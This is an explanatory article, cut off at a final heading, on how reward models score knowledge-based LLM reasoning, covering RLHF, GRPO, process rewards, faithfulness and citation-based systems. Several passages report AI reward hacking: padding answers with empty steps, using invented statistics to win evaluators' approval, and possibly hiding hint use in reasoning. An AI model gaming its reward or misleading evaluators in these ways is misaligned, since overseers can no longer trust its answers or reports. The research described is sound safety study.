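# Reward models for language models that reason with knowledge

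## What reward models are and why knowledge is hard to score

A reward model is a program that takes a question and a response and scores how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train large language models, which generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The language model being trained is called the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score replaces human judgement because people could not judge every response in a training run, so where the score is wrong, training pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

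Many questions require both facts and inference. To answer "Which river flows through the city where Marie Curie was born?", a model must know that she was born in Warsaw and that the Vistula flows through it, and combine these facts. Knowledge-integrated reasoning is reasoning whose steps rely on facts about the world, and a multi-hop question is one that takes two or more facts to answer. A score for such an answer should depend on both the facts and how the response combines them, but most standard scoring methods do not separate the two.

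### From human comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people's preferences. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT. Lambert treats their procedure as the canonical recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

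Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, using answers that human contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 more prompts, they sampled between four and nine responses each and had contractors rank them. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all these pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the comparisons from each prompt together in one training example. The reward model was a smaller version of the fine-tuned language model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), whose last layer they replaced with one that outputs a single number.

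To turn comparisons into scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the person actually made:

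loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the formula gives a 73% probability that the person prefers the chosen response, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had preferred the other response, its probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31, and training would push the two scores towards the opposite order.

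The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability and loss as scores of 2 and 1. The scores therefore have no fixed zero, and no particular score indicates that a response is true. If both responses in a pair are false and the contractor prefers the better-written one, the reward model learns to score it higher, and nothing in the loss indicates that both are false.

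With the reward model in place, Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts to maximise, on average over its own responses,

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π(y | x) the probability that the policy now gives to that response, and π₀(y | x) the probability that the starting model gave to it. The second term is a penalty for drift. If training has made a response twenty times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 3.0, and with β set to 0.1 the policy pays 0.3 points of reward for it. (Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.)

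The drift penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only near the responses it was fitted on. As the policy changes, its text moves further from anything the contractors ranked. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that the reward model then has to extrapolate. A policy can exploit the resulting errors to raise its score without improving, which is called reward hacking. The penalty slows this down but adds no information about which facts are right.

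The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. In cross-validation, reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors held out of training 69.6% of the time. The reward models therefore predicted a contractor's preferences about as well as another contractor would. Contractors also favoured the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of cases. But these figures measure preference and don't show whether the preferred responses were true. Ouyang and colleagues also prioritised helpfulness when their criteria conflicted during training, and asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

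### How a score changes the policy

Training algorithms do not use the raw score directly. They use the advantage, which is how much better or worse a response did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the tokens of a response more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs an extra large model to estimate the baseline. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a cheaper variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and much of the later work on reasoning uses it. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and takes the group's average reward as the baseline:

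advantage of response i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four responses to the Curie question names the right river, and the reward is 1 for that river and 0 for any other. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. In standard GRPO, every token in a response receives that response's advantage. As in PPO, a clipping rule limits how much the policy gains from changing a token's probability in one update. GRPO includes the drift penalty in the same objective.

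If all four responses are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages most when nearly all responses get the same result. With one correct response in sixteen, the correct one receives an advantage of about +3.9; with eight correct in sixteen, each correct one receives +1. Without the division, the figures would be 0.94 and 0.5. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions with nearly uniform results, and notes that a later variant drops the division, which weakens the signal from hard questions that the policy rarely answers correctly. For a factual question, the division amplifies the rare correct answer whether it is a real recollection or a lucky guess.

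### Kinds of reward

An outcome reward is a single reward for the whole response, usually for its final answer. A process reward goes to parts of a response, such as a reasoning step, a sentence or a search query. In the notation of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, an outcome reward model scores the problem together with the complete reasoning, while a process reward model scores each step given the problem and the steps before it. (Usage varies. Lambert keeps "outcome reward model" for a narrower design that predicts, at every token, whether the final answer will be correct.)

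The difference matters for facts because an outcome reward can reinforce a false statement and penalize a true one. Suppose the one correct response to the Curie question reads: "Marie Curie was born in Kraków. The Vistula flows through Kraków. The answer is the Vistula." The birthplace is wrong, but the river is right because the Vistula also flows through Warsaw, where she was born. An outcome reward gives this response 1, and GRPO applies the +1.73 to all its tokens, including those in the false sentence. If a failed response correctly says she was born in Warsaw but names the wrong river, its true sentence gets −0.58 along with the rest. Over many questions these errors may average out, since true premises lead to right answers more often than false ones do, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular fact.

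A process reward could penalise only the Kraków sentence. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that uses process rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that follow. Step labels are hard to get. Human annotation is expensive, so many developers estimate labels automatically by letting a model continue from a given step many times and counting how often it reaches the right final answer. Pan and colleagues distinguish such value labels, which estimate future success, from correctness labels, which concern the step itself. The two can differ greatly for a factual chain. Continuations from "born in Kraków" will mostly reach the right answer, the Vistula, so a value label would rate the false step highly.

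Process rewards also have a mixed record as training signals. Liu and colleagues reviewed direct comparisons and found that process rewards were often better than outcome rewards for choosing among finished responses or guiding a search through possible steps. The advantage was less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes did better and noisy step scores allowed severe reward hacking, possibly because there were too few good step annotations.

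Reward models also differ in their output. A scalar reward model, like the one for InstructGPT, returns a number with no explanation. A generative reward model writes out its assessment before giving its verdict. A judge is similar, but it is a language model that a developer has only prompted, not trained, to grade another model's output.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built *RM-R1*, a generative reward model, in two stages. They first trained it to imitate assessments written by stronger models, then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the known preference and −1 when it did not. Averaged over three benchmarks for reward models, their best version scored 81.5, against 78.8 for the best scalar model, which was more than twice its size. That lead came entirely from RM-Bench, where it won by 83.9 to 70.9. The scalar model was ahead on RewardBench, by 95.1 to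 90.9, and on the third benchmark by less than a point. Which type of model scores higher therefore depends on the test, which partly explains why Lambert describes generative reward models as tending to trail on such evaluations, while Liu and colleagues report that they typically win in some reasoning settings. The biggest gains in *RM-R1* were in mathematics and code.

For questions that need calculation, multi-step inference or domain knowledge, the reward model in *RM-R1* first works out its own answer and then compares the two responses with it. This is sensible in mathematics, where the model can recheck its working. But if the answer depends on a fact that the model has wrong, it will compare the responses with a wrong answer and prefer whichever one shares its mistake.

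All the scorers described so far are learned, whereas a verifiable reward comes from a fixed check. The 0-or-1 reward in the Curie example is one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule, in which the reward is 1 if a checker finds the response equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of tests the program must pass. Lambert dates the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to late 2024 and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. The last stage of R1's training still used learned scorers, combining verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models of general preferences.

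Liu and colleagues point out that verifiable rewards require problems with accessible answers, and that many of them judge only the end of the response. A smaller problem with factual questions is that a correct answer can have more than one name. If the reference answer is "Vistula", a checker that compares strings would give 0 to "Wisła", the river's Polish name.

### Where the facts come from

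A language model can draw a fact from its parameters or from a document in its input. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and stores in its parameters, and it comes without a source or a date. A document in the input may come from the user or from a search. In retrieval, a search program selects passages that seem relevant to the question from a collection such as an encyclopaedia or the web, and adds them to the input before the model answers.

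The InstructGPT evaluation measured faithfulness, meaning support by the supplied documents, separately from correctness, meaning truth whatever the documents say. To test faithfulness, Ouyang and colleagues used tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. To test correctness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to draw out falsehoods, and InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They cautioned that the two measures together captured only a small part of truthfulness.

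Like the policy, a reward model can rely on its own parameters or read external sources. In Liu and colleagues' general definition, its input may include extra context, such as a reference answer or an external knowledge base. Developers began supplying such evidence early, with systems such as WebGPT and GopherCite that learned from human ratings of sourced answers.

### Why a factual step is expensive to check

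A proof in a formal language contains everything a program needs to check it line by line, and the result does not depend on the date or on who wrote the proof. Software tests cover less, since a faulty program can pass them, but they run in seconds and give the same result each time. This is largely why reinforcement learning took off first in mathematics and code.

A program cannot tell from the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Kraków" alone that it is false. Someone or something has to check the claim, which in practice means consulting a document. That document may be incomplete. For example, an article on Curie's research may not mention her birthplace, and that omission is not evidence against Warsaw or Kraków. The document may also be outdated. If a page names a minister who has since left office, a reward computed from it would penalize a policy for giving the correct answer. If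 the document is wrong, a response that copies it is fully supported but still false. When sources contradict one another, the scorer needs some basis for trusting one over the other.

A second language model can score answers without searching for documents. But if it learned from much the same text as the policy, it is likely to share some of the policy's errors, and it will score those errors as correct. Human raters do better only if they look things up, which takes time.

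Scoring knowledge also takes many more checks than scoring mathematics. GRPO needs a reward for every response in every group. If a group has eight responses and each makes ten factual statements, checking them all takes eighty verdicts for a single question, and each verdict may require a separate search and a reading of the results. For a mathematics question, a group of the same size needs only eight comparisons with one known answer.

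## Deciding what to reward

Every factual check takes time and money, so a developer must choose which qualities of a response to check. A reward can target a final answer that matches the reference, correct statements, faithfulness to the documents, good use of the evidence, relevance and detail, or abstention when the model lacks the knowledge. These targets often conflict, so the response that scores highest on one can score lowest on another.

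### The possible targets

The simplest target to reward is a final answer that matches the reference answer. *GlobalRAG* (2025), a method for training models on multi-hop questions, uses the common 0-or-1 check for an exact match after standard normalisation, which typically removes differences such as capital letters. It also gives a format reward of 1 if the response follows a layout that a program can read. The format reward keeps the training system working but does not measure knowledge.

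Correctness applies to everything the response asserts, including the steps before the answer. The usual score is precision, the fraction of statements that are true. A scorer can measure faithfulness the same way, as the fraction of statements that the documents support.

Use of the evidence is a broader target than faithfulness, because a response can accurately report a passage that is irrelevant to the question. It also includes how the model searches for evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, lists some of the skills involved: knowing when to search again, how to refine a weak query and when the evidence is enough.

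Relevance and detail matter because a model can achieve high precision with true statements that nobody asked for. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe a model that they asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and went on to give a large number of correct facts about immigration law. Their reward therefore has three terms:

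reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · W

T is the number of statements in the answer, and F is the number of those that a web search supports. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This also penalises very short answers, since an answer with one statement scores 0.50 if it is supported, while an answer with fifty scores 0.98 if all are supported. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

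They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of these terms and averaged the results over six benchmarks. With the precision term alone, precision rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term raised precision to 74.5% but lowered the win rate to 36.9%, because the model added general truths less pertinent to the question. The precision and relevance terms together gave 68.1% precision and a win rate of 54.4%. So adding the relevance term to the precision term lowered precision by less than two points and removed most of the padding, at least according to automatic graders, since the study had no human validation.

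Abstention is the hardest behaviour to reward correctly. "I don't know" contains no false statement, so a pure correctness reward does not penalise it, while an answer-matching reward scores it the same as a wrong answer. How much reward it should get depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

Developers often reward several qualities at once. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, combines its factuality rewards with a preference reward model for readability, a format reward and a length penalty.

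### Faithful or correct

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, argue that models often confuse faithfulness with correctness because they tend to assume that the supporting documents are right. For answers from a commercial search engine, they had annotators label each sentence as faithful or unfaithful, and other annotators then check whether it was true. (They trained a reward model on these labels.) The two labels give four combinations, which arise in different ways:

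| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The document is right and the response reports it accurately. | The document is wrong or out of date and the response repeats it. |
| Unfaithful | The document is misleading or silent, and the response draws on memory or a lucky guess. | The response invents something or misunderstands the document. |

Rewards for faithfulness and correctness agree when an answer is both supported by the documents and correct, or neither. They disagree when an answer is supported but wrong, or correct but unsupported. If the documents are accurate and complete, faithfulness is a reasonable substitute for correctness and much easier to check. If the documents contain errors, a faithfulness reward trains the policy to repeat them.

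### One question and five responses

An example from Ma and colleagues shows how the targets come apart. The question is "When was the novel 1984 written?", and the only document gives 1949 as the year of publication. George Orwell finished the book in 1948, so the reference answer is 1948. Suppose a policy produces these five responses:

- Copies the date: "Orwell wrote it in 1949."
- Answers from memory: "Orwell wrote it in 1948."
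- Separates the dates: "It came out in 1949, but Orwell wrote it in 1948."
- Invents a reason: "Orwell's publisher always took exactly a year to bring out a book. 1984 came out in 1949, so Orwell wrote it in 1948."
- Abstains: "The document doesn't give the year Orwell wrote it, so I can't say."

The scores below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Target | Copies the date | Answers from memory | Separates the dates | Invents a reason | Abstains |
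|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching final answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct statements | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Faithfulness, loose | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Faithfulness, strict | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Use of the evidence | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Relevance and detail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rows for correctness and faithfulness give the share of statements that pass. Faithfulness has two rows because the verdict on the copied date depends on how strict the scorer is. A loose scorer passes the date because 1949 appears in both the document and the response. A strict scorer requires entailment, meaning that the document, if true, must make the statement true. Orwell could have written the book before its publication in 1949, so the copied date fails.

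For use of the evidence, a response earns half a point for drawing on the document and another half if it infers no more than the document supports. For relevance and detail, it earns half a point for giving a year of writing and half for another detail about the book's history, whether or not they are true. The abstention row assumes that only the document counts as knowledge, since otherwise a policy that reliably recalls 1948 would not need to abstain.

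These differences affect training. If the five responses form a GRPO group and are rewarded for a matching final answer, the three whose final answer is 1948 each get an advantage of +0.82 and the other two get −1.22. Training then encourages the invented publishing rule as strongly as the careful distinction between the dates, and discourages the honest abstention as strongly as the false date. If loose faithfulness is the reward, the copied date gets +1.11 and the correct answer from memory gets −1.46.

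Combining targets helps, but which response scores highest depends on the weights. If a matching answer and strict faithfulness count equally, the response that separates the dates scores highest, with 1.5 points out of 2. If faithfulness counts more than twice as much as the match, abstaining scores highest.

Even the reference answer is debatable. Orwell worked on the novel for several years before finishing it in late 1948. The answer "between 1946 and 1948" would arguably be more informative than the reference, but an exact-match check would give it 0.

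### Errors of knowledge and errors of inference

The response that copies the date makes an error of inference, because it starts from a true fact, publication in 1949, and draws a conclusion that does not follow. The response that invents a reason makes an error of knowledge. Its conclusion follows from its premises, but the premise about the publisher is false. Looking up the publisher's habits would expose that false premise, but looking up the publication date would not expose the error of inference, since the date is correct.

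A single score cannot distinguish these errors. Ma and colleagues warn that a model given only a negative reward for answering 1949 may learn to rely less on the document, even though the document was right and the model misapplied it.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) measures the two separately within a model's reasoning. Its Knowledge Index concerns the facts used along the way:

Knowledge Index = correct factual statements / all factual statements

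Its other measure, information gain or InfoGain, concerns how far each step reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. For one step it is

log P(correct answer | question and steps so far) − log P(correct answer | question and earlier steps)

and the score for the whole response is the average over its steps. Like the value labels for reasoning steps, InfoGain can favour a false step. The invented publishing rule in the 1984 example would lower the Knowledge Index but probably have a positive InfoGain, since it makes 1948 more likely.

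InfoGain also gives longer responses lower scores, even if they end with the same confidence in the right answer. The intermediate probabilities cancel when the gains are summed, so the total depends only on the first and last probabilities, and averaging spreads that total over more steps. If the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 80%, the average gain is 0.52 over four steps and 0.26 over eight.

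The study applied both measures to 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, some of them trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using medical and mathematical questions. The general reasoning ability of the R1-trained models did not transfer well to medicine. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, raised accuracy in both domains but reduced InfoGain by 38.9% on average (the paper also gives 37.1%). Some of that drop may be due to longer reasoning rather than worse steps. Fine-tuning was still important in medicine, where the models needed the domain knowledge.

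Reinforcement learning improved medical reasoning by removing inaccurate or irrelevant facts from it, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. The Knowledge Index rose by 12.4 points according to one figure in the paper and 10.53 according to another. In medicine, at least, false premises seem to have led to wrong answers often enough for an answer-only reward to discourage them. But the models were small, and GPT-4o graded the knowledge, so its mistakes could affect the index.

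*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* separates the two without examining individual steps. It compares the answers a model gives immediately with those it gives after thinking, treating the immediate answers as retrieved knowledge and the change as the contribution of reasoning. Across 15 models and three datasets, thinking helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry but could hurt in domains that depended mainly on knowledge. The division is rough, since an immediate answer may involve some inference and thinking may help the model recall a fact.

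Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, instead divided biomedical test questions into knowledge and reasoning subsets. Fine-tuning on examples that required a lot of reasoning, followed by GRPO, improved accuracy on both. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* assembles existing science benchmarks for a similar purpose, with a smaller set of questions that require more complex reasoning. Such divisions help diagnose a model but don't identify which sentence in a response to penalize. The Knowledge Index comes closer to a usable reward because it is based on judgments of individual statements.

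### Rewarding only the final answer

Even with all these targets available, a developer might reward only the final answer. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) points out that this method scales easily because only the final answer needs verification, and that the check usually has a clear, objective standard. Judgements of intermediate steps are more subjective and less consistent.

An answer check is also hard to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used equally weighted accuracy and format rewards to train R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, on mathematics, code and logic. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because policies had exploited them in large-scale training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) likewise says the simple accuracy reward leaves little room for unintended optimisation, though it notes that rule-based checks can fail in corner cases.

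In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, then repeated the training with a learned outcome or process reward added. The outcome reward made little difference, presumably because the true result was already available. The process reward made the model worse. In one response, five sensible steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, but the model then added a long series of empty steps, some just a single word such as "ready" or "nothing". These scored only about 0.1 to 0.2 each, but every score was positive, so each extra step raised the total, which reached 146.42.

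Adding up the step scores caused part of the problem, because a model could increase its total reward by padding its solution with empty steps. Gao and colleagues got more stable training when they subtracted a threshold from each step's score and capped the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step scoring 0.95 gets 0 and an empty step scoring 0.15 gets -0.75, so padding no longer increases the total. Their results are therefore evidence against carelessly designed process rewards more than against process rewards in general. A developer can avoid the problem altogether by rewarding only the answer.

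The last advantage of rewarding only the answer is that a model can find approaches that no annotator would have written down, because, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, any route to the right answer gets the same reward. The model's reasoning may also better reflect how it reached the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) suggests that when a reward model scores the reasoning as well as the answer, the policy learns to write reasoning that scores well. It might, for instance, omit that a hint in the prompt changed its answer if the reward model would mistake that admission for a fabrication. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to leave the reasoning unscored.

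The same freedom is the main weakness when the reasoning depends on facts. As the Curie example showed, an answer-only reward can reinforce a false premise and discourage a true one. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) argues formally that training with such a reward amplifies erroneous steps if the model does not backtrack or summarise. *ContextRL* (2026) gives a real example from a physics problem about magnets. The model mistook two facing south poles for a north and a south pole, concluded that they attracted each other, and still chose the correct option.

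The evidence is thinner for search. *What Broke & Why* describes an agent whose performance rose under an answer-only reward, then levelled off at around step 2,000. It stayed below Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters, even though the new model was bigger. The paper attributes this to the reward, which gave no guidance on how to search. But according to Chen and colleagues, Search-R1 also learned from simple questions with short, easily verified answers, so the lack of guidance can't fully explain why the new agent did worse.

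Answer-only rewards are also harder to justify when there is no short reference answer. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation, but using a learned reward model to judge whether a free-form answer matches the reference. The policy can then exploit a learned scorer again, because the check is no longer fixed. An essay or a biography may have no reference answer.

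Many developers therefore keep the answer reward and add to it. *GlobalRAG* rewards planning and intermediate steps but keeps the exact-match reward, so that a well-formed response cannot earn full credit with a wrong answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) links answer-only training to an increase in false statements. It still uses an answer reward, because that reward is simple and permits a variety of methods, but adds the average factuality score of the reasoning steps.

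## Training a reward model on human judgements

Rating a factual answer is hard for someone who doesn't already know whether it is true. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to make the task easier by training models to cite sources. Raters could then check an answer against a quotation instead of researching the subject themselves.

### Comparing answers that cite sources

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could run searches, follow links and quote passages, which it then used to write a paragraph-length answer. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations on Reddit. Contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of answering questions with the browser. They also compared 21,548 pairs of answers, which took about ten minutes per pair, or about 3,600 hours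 in total.

The contractors judged whether an answer was supported, not whether it was true. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues did not require contractors to do independent research because they thought this would be difficult and subjective. The full procedure included rating each source's trustworthiness and marking the support for each claim, but most of these steps were usually optional. Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the final choice between the two answers. Even with sources available, contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, about the same rate as for InstructGPT.

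The reward model took the question and the answer with its references as input, and learned from score differences in the same way as InstructGPT's. Doubling the number of comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 0.4%. The final reward models used about 16,000 comparisons, and doubling that number again would have taken roughly 2,700 hours of labelling.

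WebGPT did best when it sampled 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Contractors preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3. Nakano and colleagues attribute the improvement to the search engine's filtering and the instructions to contractors, which both favoured reliable sources. The model still sometimes quoted poor sources, and one of its answers was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

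DeepMind's GopherCite was similar. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a 280-billion-parameter model to follow each answer with a quotation from a page that Google had found. Software restricted the quotation to words that appeared on the page. Raters saw two answers to a question. They marked whether each was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, then chose the better answer. An answer could pass one test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that said so. The raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain anything.

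The training data contained 33,242 rated pairs, all from raters who had agreed closely with the researchers in a trial. From these pairs, a 7-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict both the raters' choice and whether each answer was supported and plausible:

loss = ½ (loss on the choice + loss on "supported and plausible")

The reward model's input included the quotation but not the rest of the page, to match what the raters saw. This kept the comparison fair but prevented the reward model from detecting quotations taken out of context.

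When the fine-tuned model generated one answer to each of 115 factual questions, raters found 50.4% of the answers supported and plausible. This rose to 80.0% when the reward model chose the best of 64 answers for each question, close to the 83.5% for human-written answers with evidence from Wikipedia. On 121 ELI5 questions, the best version reached 66.9%. The samples were small, with margins of error of about six or seven points.

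GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA show that an answer can be supported by its source and still be false. Raters marked 59.3% of its answers as supported and plausible, but only 22.2% as truthful and informative, hardly more than the 21.2% for the original model without citations. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation encourages such answers, because few web pages deny that Red Bull gives people wings, so a true answer is hard to support with a quotation. GopherCite also accepted whatever pages Google returned, whereas WebGPT's contractors were told to consider whether sources were trustworthy. This difference may partly explain why only WebGPT improved on this test.

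Both groups also warned about cherry-picking. A policy can raise its reward by choosing quotations that raters find convincing, even if most of the evidence points the other way. Raters who read only the quotation cannot detect this.

### Labelling particular errors

When an annotator chooses between two long answers, the developer cannot tell which sentences decided the choice. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected labels for particular errors, such as a false sentence or an irrelevant part of one. They trained separate reward models for factual errors, irrelevance and missing information, and rewarded the policy after each segment of text instead of only at the end. A developer can change the policy's behaviour by weighting the reward models differently.

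On long-form questions, this method produced fewer errors of every type than training on overall preferences. Wu and colleagues report that when people compared the two methods' answers for completeness, this method won 19.5% of the time, lost 9.5% and tied 71%. Training on overall preferences increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence compared with the supervised model it started from, but it also greatly reduced factual errors. Preferences can therefore carry useful information about facts, at least in some conditions.

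*FoRAG* (2024) applies the same idea to answers based on web searches, but with automatic labels instead of human ones. A language model splits each sentence into single factual claims, and an automatic evaluation checks them. If the combined result is a fraction instead of a yes or no, the reward model learns to predict it by minimising the squared error. For example, the target could be 0.67 for a sentence with two of its three claims supported.

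### Why preferences are weak evidence of truth

Contractors for WebGPT and GopherCite had sources and detailed instructions. Much preference data comes from people who have neither and spend about a minute on each comparison. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo argue in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that such raters look for shortcuts, so they are more likely to judge fluency or complexity than facts, which take more effort to check.

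To test this, they had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error in 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer had the largest effect. Factual errors, and misrepresentations of the text supplied in the request, lowered the score much less. Raters also agreed less about factual errors (an agreement score of 0.64) than about refusals (0.94).

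Crowdworkers misjudged factuality even when asked directly about factual errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' error labels with their own careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers had designed the experiment, so they were not neutral judges, but the result suggests that a policy can earn a better factuality rating by sounding more certain.

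Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that raters give confident answers higher scores or that better answers sound more confident. Llama 2, the only model in the experiment known to have had extensive preference training, was more assertive than the others at the same quality score. This result is consistent with the concern that preference training increases assertiveness, but it comes from only one model.

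*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks where the researchers knew the correct result. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO.

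The reading task was tried with each of two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who usually wrote two or three simple tests.

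The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. They approved more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
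|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so its results don't simply reflect a different mix of correct and incorrect answers.

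Wen and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people could not account for the result. The evaluators also did not try less hard, since the readers used their full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers trained a model with the true result as its reward, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

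Before training, the model often argued for wrong answers inconsistently, sometimes starting with one option and ending with the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One answer used made-up statistics to support a false claim about academic publishing, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The model's wrong programs also became harder to read and passed all the tests evaluators wrote for them.

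Nobody could read the whole passage carefully in the three minutes allowed, so the experiment shows what happens when evaluators can check only part of an answer. It doesn't show how they would do with an hour, or how well they would judge answers from larger models. The evaluators also gave a single verdict on each answer, and Wen and colleagues left open whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit.

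### Separating faithfulness from correctness

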